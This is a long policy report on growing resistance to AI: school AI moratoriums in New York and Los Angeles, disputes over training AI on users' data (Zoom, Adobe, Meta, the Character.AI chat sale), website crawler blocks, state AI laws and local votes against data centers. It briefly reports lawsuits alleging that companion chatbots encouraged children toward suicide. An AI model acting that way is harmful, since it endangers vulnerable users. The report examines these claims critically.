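The Los Angeles school district went further and gave less warning. It announced its block on pupils' use of AI tools at the first meeting of a committee that the school board had created in June to write an AI policy. The block affects an estimated 378,000 pupils for the 2026–27 school year. Pupils aged 13 and over could previously use approved AI tools after a lesson on responsible use.

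Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that board members on the committee had not expected the announcement. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to ask for a moratorium and edited their speeches at the podium to thank the district. The committee will recommend a longer-term policy by the end of the school year.

The block applies to school laptops and tablets, and to personal devices only when a pupil signs in with a district profile. The district enforces it with Lightspeed, a program that filters websites and apps. The district's interim chief information officer said that Lightspeed can also record pupils' use of each app "to the second," and that the district will let parents, teachers and the board see the figures. So the new limits on technology give the district a detailed new record of children's behavior, collected by an outside company's software.

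Limits on AI in schools are hard to enforce technically. Walker (2026) noted in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that Google's Gemini can appear when pupils run an ordinary search on school Chromebooks.

### What carried over from inBloom

Haimson's two organizations from the inBloom years, Class Size Matters and the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, joined the AI coalition, and she used the same blog. Local parent councils had co-sponsored her Brooklyn town hall in 2013, and by mid-April 2026 five of the city's parent-led community education councils had passed resolutions calling for a moratorium.

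Suspicion of officials' ties to business also returned. In 2011 Haimson had written about Rupert Murdoch and Bill Gates. *While we rally for a moratorium on AI, DOE officials mingle* (NYC Public School Parents, April 2026) reported that at least 18 senior city education officials had attended a conference in San Diego co-sponsored by Google during the week of the City Hall rally.

The complaint that nobody had asked parents also returned. Haimson said the department had repeatedly promised to let her working group comment on the guidance before publication but never did. The department's advisory council, which did help with the guidance, included industry representatives. inBloom's opponents had wanted each parent to be able to refuse, but the AI petition asks for a pause for everyone and a public process for writing rules. It doesn't request an opt-out, which would have done little for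 parents who thought AI was damaging how the whole class was taught.

The campaigners' legal case rests on Education Law 2-d, which New York passed in 2014, the year it banned inBloom. Their main claims about data vary in strength:

- **Using pupils' work to improve products.** HMH's privacy agreement for its writing program Writable links to a page stating that the company uses data for "product improvement." Haimson calls this a violation of 2-d. The state's 2020 regulations support her, since they treat improving a product as a commercial use of pupils' identifiable data. HMH could answer that it removes names first, or that its contract with the city overrides a general web page. No court has ruled on the point.
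- **Voice recordings.** The petition objects that Amira records children's voices and that parents cannot find out what happens to the recordings. It cites state guidance that schools should not allow the collection of biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or voice, without parents' input. But the passage quoted on Haimson's slides only requires schools to "consider" parental input, alongside privacy, civil rights and whether the tool works. Amira may well have satisfied that.
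- **The city's own security.** A state comptroller's audit found that the school system's policy "does not fully align" with the national cybersecurity framework, according to Economic Liberties, an advocacy group that also wants a moratorium. The 2020 regulations require districts to follow that framework, so this is a real compliance problem. The council members went further and blamed the failings for more than 100 breaches, but their letter gives no evidence that one caused the other.

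The petition also asserts, without giving a count, that "most" AI programs in schools mine pupils' data for commercial purposes. Haimson's examples from several vendors' privacy policies justify an investigation but cannot establish what most companies do. The non-disclosure agreements her working group ran into made it difficult for anyone outside the department to check.

### How much of the campaign was about data?

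Privacy is one of the four arguments in the petition, but it was less prominent at the April rally. Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026) prints statements from ten adults, four of whom mention privacy or surveillance. Haimson's statement does not mention either, and instead covers the lack of consultation, the quality of children's education and their safety.

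Data was more important in the council members' letter. Their first complaint was that the draft guidance did nothing to strengthen privacy, but they used the words "most crucially" for its lack of any plan to deal with the risks to learning and mental health.

Haimson's slides list six kinds of risk, only one of which is privacy, yet nearly all of her complaints about named products concern data. Data still mattered so much to the campaign because parents could compare a company's public privacy policy with New York's Education Law 2-d, and campaigners could call a violation illegal. A claim that a program weakens children's reasoning needs a study, and no New York law forbids a school to buy a product that teaches badly.

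The city mostly answered the other arguments. Mamdani said that parents deserved to know that "their children's data won't be mined by big tech." But the moratorium applies to software with generative AI that pupils use, whatever data it collects. A company can still hold a second-grader's records if its program has no such feature. The city kept its existing privacy review of vendors and promised to add checks on bias and on whether products help children learn.

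Switching off Amira's AI should stop it from recording children, but parents still have to rely on the city's contract to govern what happens to the recordings the company already has.

### The new arguments

The most important new argument was about learning. Campaigners fear that pupils who get answers from a machine will not develop the skills to find them. The petition cites an MIT study that found less brain activity in students who wrote essays with AI, and adds that there is increasing evidence that AI "rewires your brain." That claim goes beyond the study, because lower activity during a task does not show a lasting change. Campaigners also relied on a Brookings Institution report, based on more than 400 studies and consultations in 50 countries, which concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits.

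Shael Polakow-Suransky, a former deputy chancellor who now runs Bank Street College, described a Bronx class learning to turn fractions into decimals with an AI tutor. Many pupils reached the right answers, but few seemed to understand them, and the teacher was too busy fixing technical problems to help. His account covers only one classroom, but it is an example of what the campaigners feared.

On mental health, the petition cites lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged children to kill themselves. The lawsuits involve companion and general-purpose chatbots, which pupils mostly use outside school. They support the city's ban on companion chatbots better than they would support a ban on an AI fractions tutor.

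Opposition to screens was building before the AI campaign. Parents had watched schools hand out laptops, and New York had recently banned phones during the school day. Haimson told Fortune that the phone ban took more than ten years and that "we can't afford that again," as Gioino (2026) reported in *Mamdani to New York City kids*. Los Angeles limited screen time in June, before it blocked AI.

Climate groups brought a fourth concern. The petition quotes an estimate that data centers worldwide would use as much electricity by 2026 as countries like Japan or Russia. It does not estimate the share that comes from schools, which is surely tiny. The argument makes more sense as the petition puts it, as a demand that a large public buyer refuse to support the industry.

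These additions widened the alliance. Opposition to inBloom had united progressive critics of testing with conservatives who feared federal control. The AI coalition was mostly on the left, and included Climate Families NYC, two groups from the Democratic Socialists of America and a caucus of the teachers' union. The headline of a 2026 opinion article in City & State, *Dems and GOP agree, we need an AI moratorium*, shows that it also found supporters elsewhere.

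### The case against a ban

Supporters of AI in schools argue that pupils will need to know how to use it. More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, signed a letter calling for mandatory computer science and AI courses in every high school. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, praised the city for listening to all sides on its policy but wanted older pupils to have more than an hour a week with career tools. The disagreement is partly about quantity, since the city does require AI lessons in high school, though the required ninety minutes a year is very little.

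Others argue that some pupils would lose useful help. Janice Jackson, who formerly ran Chicago's public schools, told Walker that technology lets teachers adapt lessons for children with special needs or limited English. New York's exemptions cover much of this help, although they depend on the school recognizing the need. Dan Weisberg, another former deputy chancellor in New York, argued that AI can help teachers find the pupils who are furthest behind and plan their catch-up lessons. The moratorium also allows this, since it does not restrict teachers' planning.

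The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman promotes Alpha School, a network of private schools where children spend two hours a day on academic work with AI software. Its Manhattan campus charges close to $65,000 a year. Alpha claims its pupils rank in the top 1 to 2 percent nationally, but it does not have to report results to the state, and the children of parents who can pay that much would probably score well at most schools.

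A different criticism is that the moratorium protects the wrong things. In November, *AI moratorium is not protecting Black children* (Kirkland, 2026), an opinion article in the New York Amsterdam News, argued that the pause has failed to keep harmful educational technology away from Black pupils. This is not an argument for more AI. An earlier opinion article in The Hechinger Report shows how such harm could continue under a ban like New York's. It cited a study in which AI assistants for teachers recommended harsher treatment of struggling pupils whose names sounded Black, and proposed that districts buy only AI tools that have passed a test for bias.

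New York's moratorium stops young children from using AI but lets their teachers use it to plan. The city forbids schools to use AI to monitor behavior or decide placements, which should prevent the worst cases. But a teacher can still ask an AI assistant for ideas about a difficult child, and the city's review of products does not yet test for bias. The critics are right about this gap, and a longer or wider ban on pupils' use would not close it.

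### What researchers have found about AI tutors

Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research paid for by companies that stood to profit. Walker describes the research as mixed. Some studies have found that personalized AI tutors can improve learning, while others have linked writing essays with AI to weaker critical thinking.

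Both findings could be true, because a tutor that makes pupils practice is different from a chatbot that writes for them. New York made the same distinction in its pilots. Officials said they had chosen writing and math tools that leave the thinking to the pupil, and they excluded chatbots such as ChatGPT.

According to the petition, a RAND Corporation report found no gains in teaching or learning from AI in schools. A lack of gains is a reason not to spend money on AI, but it is not evidence of harm.

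The best test of Mamdani's claim would be a trial, run by researchers the vendor does not pay, that randomly assigns which elementary and middle school classes get an AI tutor. The city cannot run one in its own classrooms during the moratorium, which bans the tools in those grades.

### Since September

The idea has spread to other cities, so far mainly as a demand. In Chicago, school board candidates signed a pledge in early September for a three-year moratorium. In Rhode Island, a petition seeks a pause through eighth grade. *Pause Generative A.I. in Providence's Pre-K–8 Classrooms* cites a survey of more than 760,000 students in 91 countries in which those who avoided AI did better academically. The survey cannot show that AI caused the difference, because struggling students may be more likely to use it.

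Utah has restricted AI in schools while still letting educators use it, according to Brookings' *3 reasons why going slow to go fast is the right approach*. In New York, Robert Carroll, who chairs the Assembly's committee on libraries and education technology, has introduced a bill similar to the city's policy. If the bill passed, the restrictions would no longer depend on whether the mayor renews them next summer.

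In an August letter, the Department of Education warned against confusing school technology with consumer technology but accepted that limits on devices are a local decision, K-12 Dive reported.

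## How have people responded to the use of their data to build AI?

People have often objected when they learned that a company might train AI on their data, and several companies changed their plans within weeks. Zoom ruled out training on its customers' calls in August 2023, days after the news spread. Meta delayed training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. According to the companies, both objections came before training began. The timing mattered because nobody can reliably remove one person's posts from a finished AI model, whereas New York's legislature could order the destruction of the records inBloom held.

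### Where AI developers get data

Developers get training data from four main sources, and an individual has a different chance to refuse at each.

| Source | Who decides | What an individual can do |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The website's owner, who can ask crawlers to stay away | Very little, unless the website is their own |
| Data bought from other companies | The buyer and the seller | Object afterwards, if the buyer allows it |
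| Posts, files and chats on the developer's own service | The developer, within the law | Opt out if there is a way to, or stop using the service |
| Records held by schools, hospitals and employers | The institution, under its contract and the law | Depend on the institution to refuse |

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that lists what each crawler should leave alone. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) explains that this convention began in 1995 and that the major search engines respect it, but that it has no legal force. The choice also belongs to the site's owner, so people who post on a forum cannot edit its robots.txt to protect their own posts.

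People have even less control over data that developers buy. In June 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority warned that Meta bought data from other companies to train its AI (HmbBfDI, 2024). It said the data might cover people with no Meta account, who could object only afterwards.

Institutions can refuse or agree to the use of data on behalf of everyone in them. In *Zoom is not using your university data to train AI* (2023), Boise State University told staff and students that its own contract with Zoom overrode the company's new terms and that it had no plans ever to opt in. New York's education department agreed on students' behalf to share their data with inBloom.

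### Four disputes

The disputes below involve two changes to terms of service, one plan to train on social media posts and one sale. Character.AI is a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters.

| Dispute | What the company did | How it responded to objections | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Changed its terms, March 2023 | Ruled out AI training, August 11, 2023 | Five months with little notice, then about a week |
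| Adobe | Changed its terms, February 17, 2024 | Ruled out AI training, June 18, 2024 | Over three months with little notice, then about two weeks |
| Meta | Began notifying Europeans, May 22, 2024 | Paused June 14, 2024; resumed May 27, 2025 | 23 days to the pause, which lasted over 11 months |
| Character.AI | Signed a contract to sell users' chats, November 16, 2026 | Left out under-18s' accounts, December 2, 2026 | Nine days after 42 attorneys general objected |

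For comparison, New York banned inBloom 13 months after the first national news report about it.

### Zoom and Adobe

Zoom changed its terms to give itself a perpetual, worldwide license to use, modify and build on its customers' content, according to a clause quoted by ISACA, an association of technology auditors. The change drew little attention until August 2023, when the website Stack Diary reported that the terms allowed Zoom to train AI on users' data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that people were especially worried about therapy sessions and legal matters, and that there was no clear way to opt out.

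Zoom replied on August 7 that it did not train its models on audio, video or chat "without customer consent." Zoom's customer is the account holder, so a therapist might have been able to consent for a patient. Four days later Zoom removed the condition and stated that it used no customer content to train its own or anyone else's AI models (Zoom, 2023). The company said it had changed its terms in March to explain who owned the content on its platform and how Zoom used it.

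Thacker (2024) reports that most Adobe customers noticed the changes to its terms only when a pop-up required them to accept the terms before they could go on using programs such as Photoshop. The pop-up drew attention to Adobe's access to their work but did not explain the reason for it. Artists and designers then found that the terms included a license to "reproduce, publicly display, distribute, modify" their content (Malwarebytes, *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change*, 2024).

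Adobe said it had never planned to train AI on customers' work. Axios' *Adobe codifies pledge not to train AI on customer data* (2024) describes the changes that caused the uproar as largely unrelated to AI. Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, told Axios that Adobe needed to use customers' files for tasks such as making thumbnails.

That explanation is plausible, because an online service has to copy a file to store it and adapt it to show a preview. But a license broad enough for thumbnails may also be broad enough for AI training, and customers could not tell from the terms which use Adobe intended. They may have been wrong about its intentions, but they gained a written promise.

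Both companies backed down quickly and completely. They lost little by doing so, since both said they were not training on the content anyway. They also had paying customers who could leave. Meta, which had a training run planned, conceded much less.

### Meta in Europe

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the European Union, that it wanted to train its AI on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. Meta relied on the "legitimate interests" provision of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, rather than asking users for consent. The provision lets a company use personal data without consent if people's rights do not outweigh its reasons, but people may object.

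Meta defended this approach in a company post, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024). Fratta wrote that a model trained without Europeans' posts would not understand their languages and culture well, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. Meta had sent more than two billion notices with a link to an objection form, which he said users could reach in three clicks. But The Decoder reported that users had to explain how Meta's use of their data affected them personally and that Meta would review each request.

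noyb, a privacy organization in Vienna led by the activist Max Schrems, complained to several national regulators. On June 14 Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request, made on behalf of regulators across Europe. The company called this "a step backwards for European innovation."

In September the Irish Data Protection Commission asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a formal opinion. When Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead, it said the Board had "affirmed" that Meta's original approach was legal, according to Fortune (2025). The Irish regulator's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) describes the opinion more modestly, as general criteria for regulators to apply when they assess a company's use of personal data.

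On May 14, noyb sent Meta a letter threatening to seek an injunction over AI training on EU data, according to The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025). Training was due to begin 13 days later, and by August noyb said it had begun.

The pause improved users' position. The Irish regulator lists these changes: a longer notice period, a simpler in-app objection form, filters to limit the personal data in the training set and in the model's answers, and advice on making old posts private. Users also no longer had to give a reason for objecting.

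However, Meta would still use a person's posts unless that person objected. In 2024, Fratta had written that Meta also expected to use people's conversations with its AI "in the future." Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) added those conversations to the plan, since its chatbot had launched in Europe the month before.

HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) sets out what an objection cannot do:

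- It does not cover photos of the person on other people's accounts.
- It does not cover conversations with Meta's chatbot, for which there is no way to object.
- It does not undo training that has already happened.

People without a Meta account could also object, but they had to provide more details and supporting documents than account holders did.

### The sale of Character.AI

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell its assets, including its users' conversations, to pay its creditors. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or physicians, and had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicide.

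Three days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect consumers in any sale (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*). The first bid was $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before Character.AI chose its offer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reported that the deal needed a court order allowing Character.AI to transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again, and that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

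On November 23, 42 attorneys general from both parties objected to a plan to auction off Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have to delete a user's data on request and could sell it again. Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Oregon's attorney general said that no court should approve such a deal, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

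The coalition asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and to set conditions to protect everyone else. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), North Carolina's attorney general said the court had ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data.

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said that the buyer would keep the service running and receive users' information, except for under-18 accounts and data. The court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing set for December 7 and 8, 2026.

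The attorneys general seem to have won part of what they asked for. The company did not say why it left out the minors' accounts, but it had offered them for sale until the states objected. The exclusion may miss many children, because a child who signed up with a false birth date probably counts as an adult. The announcement gives adults the buyer's commitment to "high safety and privacy standards" but mentions no right to have their chats deleted before the transfer.

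A separate dispute concerned the AI models. Character.AI agreed to license some of its intellectual property to Disney for $20 million, and the models will go to Smirks and Pangs. The states also objected to the Disney license. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the models might derive from data the company had no legal right to collect, and that the court should stop the sale until it knew how the company had built them.

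This objection goes further than the one about chats. If Character.AI trained its models on children's conversations, excluding the children's accounts from the sale would not remove what the models learned from them. The argument against delaying the sale is that a bankrupt company loses value every week and its creditors bear the loss. Jones accepts that the court would want to sell before the company loses value, but thinks the legal questions should be settled first.

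### Websites close their doors

Website owners have refused the use of their data on a much larger scale than individual users have. Longpre and colleagues studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large public collections of web text that developers use for training. They selected about 4,000 of the sites that supplied the most text and a random sample of 10,000 others, then used the Internet Archive's saved copies to track each site's robots.txt and terms of service monthly from January 2016 to April 2024.

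"Consent in Crisis", a 2024 study of three collections of web text used to train AI, counts text as restricted if its source site completely barred at least one crawler run by a group of AI companies and web archives. About 1 percent of the text in the three collections was restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7 percent was by April 2024. Over the same period, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent among the largest sites, and from 3 to nearly 45 percent among the largest news sites.

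The rise in restrictions began just after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names that let website owners refuse AI training without disappearing from search results. Some of the rise may therefore come from owners who already objected and now had a way to refuse. Longpre and colleagues also do not treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent.

The figures overstate how much text any one developer lost, because a site that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted. The largest sites in C4 barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 percent of their text, Google's AI crawler from 9.8 percent and Meta's from 4.1 percent. The new restrictions also did not affect copies already made. C4 dates from a crawl in April 2019, so a newspaper that barred AI crawlers in 2023 was four years too late to keep its articles out.

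*Consent in Crisis* forecast that another 2 to 4 percent of the text would become restricted by April 2025. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined what happens when owners change their minds, though it did not test that forecast. The study looked at CommonPool, a collection of image links and captions drawn from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that obeys robots.txt. Yet 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files named Common Crawl's crawler. According to the study, many owners probably refused only after Common Crawl had archived their pages. A developer who downloads the images today under another crawler's name can still take them from sites that have refused.

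In July 2025 Cloudflare, which by its own count carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly added sites, so owners now have to choose to let them in. It also began testing a system that lets owners charge for each page crawled. Blocking is stronger than a request in a site's robots.txt file, which crawlers can ignore, although a crawler disguised as an ordinary visitor may still get through.

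None of this gives much power to the people who wrote the pages. News sites, forums and social media accounted for most of the restrictions, and forums and social media depend on posts written by their users. A site owner who can charge for access also has a reason to allow it, and may not share the money with those users.

### What people say and what they do

In 2025 noyb paid the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. noyb (2025) reports that almost 75 percent had heard of Meta's plans to use their data to train AI, and only 7 percent wanted it to.

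noyb was fighting Meta when it commissioned the survey, and "want" is a demanding standard. A user who did not care either way would probably not have said yes, so 7 percent in favor does not mean that 93 percent were opposed. The figure for awareness is useful in a different way. Meta had notified all its European users in both 2024 and 2025, and about a quarter of the Germans surveyed still had not heard of the plan. They could not have used an objection form they did not know about.

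noyb used the survey to make a legal argument. Whether a company has a legitimate interest depends partly on what users can reasonably expect, and noyb said that a use hardly anyone wants fails that test. But people can expect a thing they dislike, and Meta could answer that most users had heard of its plans. Its answer is weaker for old posts. Someone who shared holiday photos in 2010 could not have expected them to train a chatbot, and Meta's plan covered public posts from every past year.

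The fact that over a billion people now use AI is weak evidence that most of them accept how companies build it. A person can find a chatbot useful and still object to how it was trained, just as a parent could like a school's software and dislike inBloom. Companies also often combine the choice to use AI with the choice to contribute training data. Europeans, for example, can't use Meta's chatbot and keep their conversations out of its training data. Character.AI's users confided in its characters while its policy promised not to sell their information, so they had accepted a service that made that promise.

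Objections would be better evidence, but neither Fratta's post nor the Irish regulator's statement gives the number of people who objected. That number would also be hard to interpret because, as with England's health records, people who never object may not know that they can. A fairer test would be to ask every user to choose yes or no, with neither answer preselected.

### Leaving is easier than taking data back

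Because children have to go to school, New York's parents could not keep their children's records out of inBloom by refusing to deal with it, and those who objected had to persuade the legislature. Most users of an AI product can leave it, as angry Zoom customers could by switching to a rival. This difference helps explain why the disputes over AI have been short.

Closing an account protects people less than it seems to, though. A designer whose work depends on Adobe's programs would find it hard to leave. Others never had an account to close, such as the patient on a therapist's Zoom call, the friend in someone else's Instagram photo and the person whose details Meta bought.

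inBloom's opponents also won something that people who object to AI training cannot yet get, the destruction of records that New York had already uploaded. A Facebook user in Germany who objects today keeps their posts out of Meta's future training, but whatever its models learned from those posts since May 27, 2025 stays in them.

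## How fast is distrust of AI turning into law?

States are passing AI laws faster than they passed student-data laws, but most of the AI laws passed in 2025 imposed no requirements on the companies that build or sell AI. That year, 46 states passed at least one AI law, while no more than 21 states passed student-data laws in any single year. Towns have acted more forcefully, because residents can refuse a data center, a large building that houses the computers AI runs on. On November 3, 2026, local voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

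### Bills, laws and states

No single tracker covers the whole period, so the table combines several sources. The counts of bills and laws for 2023 and 2024 come from MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a running count by a firm that follows bills for its clients, and those for 2025 come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The 2026 totals are from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), as reported in Niparko (2026), *AI Regulation in 2026*. The numbers of states come from IAPP (2024) for 2023 and 2024, and from Brennen (2026), *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, for 2025 and 2026. Brennen directs a technology policy center at New York University (NYU).

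| Year | Bills | Laws | Share of bills enacted | States with a new law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | No figure | No figure | 18 |
| 2024 | 635 | 99 | 16% | 31 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% | 46 |
| 2026 | 1,539 | 280 | 18% | 29 by July 1 |

The state figures for 2023 and 2024 include states that only adopted a resolution. The apparent doubling of laws in 2026 is probably due to the NCSL and MultiState counting differently. Brennen's center, which used the same method in both years, had counted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025.

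AI bills are no more likely to pass than student-data bills were. States enacted 15 to 22 percent of their student-data bills each year from 2014 to 2017. There are more AI laws because legislators introduce many more bills, and because "AI-related" is a broad category. MultiState's definition includes self-driving cars, facial recognition and committees to study AI.

Narrower definitions give much lower counts of AI bills. The NCSL counted 589 bills aimed at the private sector in 2025, up from 86 in 2023 (IAPP, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only 210 bills that could affect how companies develop or use AI, not far above the 182 student-data bills of 2015.

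Of the 144 AI laws that states passed in 2025, MultiState counts 67 on deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people. These laws mostly punished people who made or spread deepfakes. Another 27 laws required nothing of anyone, and 22 applied only to government. The remaining 28 set requirements for private companies that develop or use AI, the same number as all the student-data laws passed in 2015. Some of those student-data laws did not regulate companies either, so AI still has more laws that do, but the gap is much smaller than the totals suggest.

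The time from trigger to law is harder to compare, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was a product launch, not a scandal. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, about 18 months after that release, while New York banned inBloom within 14 months of its launch. New York's ban lasted, but Colorado's legislators cut their law back significantly in 2026, and Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such broad protections across the states.

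States took about three years to pass laws on the most powerful AI systems, known as frontier models. California and New York passed theirs in 2025, requiring developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois became the third state to do so in 2026, and its law also requires yearly outside audits, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

All of this is fast compared with earlier technology laws. It took 16 years, from 2002 to 2018, for every state to require companies to tell people about data breaches, according to BSA (2024), a software trade association.

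### Companion chatbots

A law passed in response to a particular scandal is a better comparison with inBloom. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, the chatbot company that is now selling its users' conversations. She alleged that one of its characters had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, just under a year after the lawsuit. New York had passed a similar law in its budget that May.

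California's law took about as long as New York's ban on inBloom, which came 13 months after the first national news report. Both periods would be longer if counted from earlier events. Setzer died 20 months before Newsom signed the law, and the campaign against inBloom began well before the first national report. Legislators in both states acted only after the complaint had become national news.

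The laws in California and New York require companies to tell users that a chatbot is not human and to deal with certain risks, including self-harm and sexual content involving minors. In the first half of 2026, state legislators introduced more than 100 companion-chatbot bills and passed 14, most of them based on those two laws. Republicans controlled eight of the states that passed bills and Democrats six. The parties differed over details, with bills that had Republican support more likely to require strong proof of age and parental oversight.

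The ban on inBloom showed that a law can pass quickly without a known victim. The lawsuits over chatbots probably helped in another way, by giving both parties a narrow subject they could agree on. Stricter proposals fared worse. Newsom vetoed another bill in 2025, the LEAD for Kids Act, and its backers turned it into a ballot initiative that would have sharply limited minors' access to chatbots, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine represents startups, which such limits would affect. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reported on December 1 that California had passed several more bills that year on chatbots and on digital replicas of real people.

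### Refusing a data center

A town can stop a data center without a new kind of law. The developer needs land with the right zoning, permits and often a tax break, and local officials can refuse all three. In many places residents can also petition for a vote. Parents and school districts in New York had no such power over inBloom.

In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a small city near Milwaukee, approved the first US referendum against data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). The measure requires the city to get voters' approval before it gives tax incentives to large projects. It did not stop the campus for Oracle and OpenAI that was already under construction there, and business groups challenged it in court.

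Seven months later, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures. The table groups the results reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), from the election site Ballotpedia.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 |
| Banned most or only large ones | 12 |
| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Passed other limits, such as a vote on each large project | 5 |
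| Refused rezoning, a permitted use or negotiating terms that a project needed | 6 |
| Voted against data centers in a non-binding question | 9 |
| Rejected a limit | 1 |

The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments, including data centers. Of the industry's 40 defeats, 31 had legal effect.

The results are not a representative sample of national opinion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Opposition there does extend beyond the towns that voted, since *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored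 a temporary ban on new construction.

Most disputes never reach a ballot. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks the opposition, counted at least 75 data centers, worth about $130 billion, that local resistance blocked or delayed between January and March 2026 (*Q1 2026*, 2026). That was roughly as many as in all of 2025. The project also found 833 active opposition groups in 49 states. The second-quarter total was smaller, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports $64 billion in halted investment.

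These figures overstate the industry's losses because they include projects that communities only delayed as well as those they stopped, and a company refused in one town can try another. The largest American technology companies planned to spend $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on data centers.

The fall in blocked projects after March also does not prove that opposition is weakening. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments that now restrict data centers before anyone proposes one. If those restrictions keep a project from being proposed, it is not counted as blocked.

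States have been more hesitant than towns. In spring 2026 Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until 2027 on new data centers that need 20 megawatts or more, but the governor vetoed it. It would have been the first statewide ban, and at least 12 other states had similar bills, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026). In November voters in some Maine towns approved three six-month moratoriums and a partial ban.

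New York's legislature also passed a moratorium. By late September, Governor Kathy Hochul had launched what her office called the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest type.

Politicians have reason to pay attention to voters' opposition to data centers. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who had voted to approve a $6 billion data center. In June, Utah voters unseated state senate president Stuart Adams, who had helped a very large project win approval, according to *Americans hate AI so much* (Mullenbach, 2026).

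### Bills, data or AI itself?

The best-known evidence about what opponents want is a May 2026 poll of 6,872 registered voters from online panels by Milltown Partners, a public affairs firm. The press reported the poll as finding that only 8 percent of opponents live near a data center.

The polling firm asked whether people *knew of* a data center near their home, and 8 percent of opponents said they did, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Many people who live near one probably don't know it. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, cites a Pew Research Center finding that about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center. Bove also reports that 8 percent of all respondents were sure they had one nearby. If so, opponents were no less likely than respondents overall to know of a data center near them, and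 the figure is weak evidence of where they live.

Milltown advises leading AI companies, which might prefer to hear that their critics object to data centers as symbols rather than to having one nearby. But the firm also published results its clients are unlikely to welcome, including that 49 percent of voters supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16 percent opposed one.

Thirty-eight percent favored a data center near their own home, 34 percent opposed one, and the rest took neither side. A Gallup poll the same month found more than 70 percent opposed. Differences in wording, or in how the pollsters recruited people, must account for much of that gap, so neither poll reliably measures how many people would fight a local project.

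The polls agree more on the reasons. In Milltown's poll, 67 percent of voters cited rising energy bills, 59 percent cited the prospect that companies would keep the gains from AI, and about half cited the local environment. Gallup's respondents most often named water, energy use and electricity prices. Neither Bove nor Axios mentions the use of people's data as a reason, although AI companies store and process that data in data centers.

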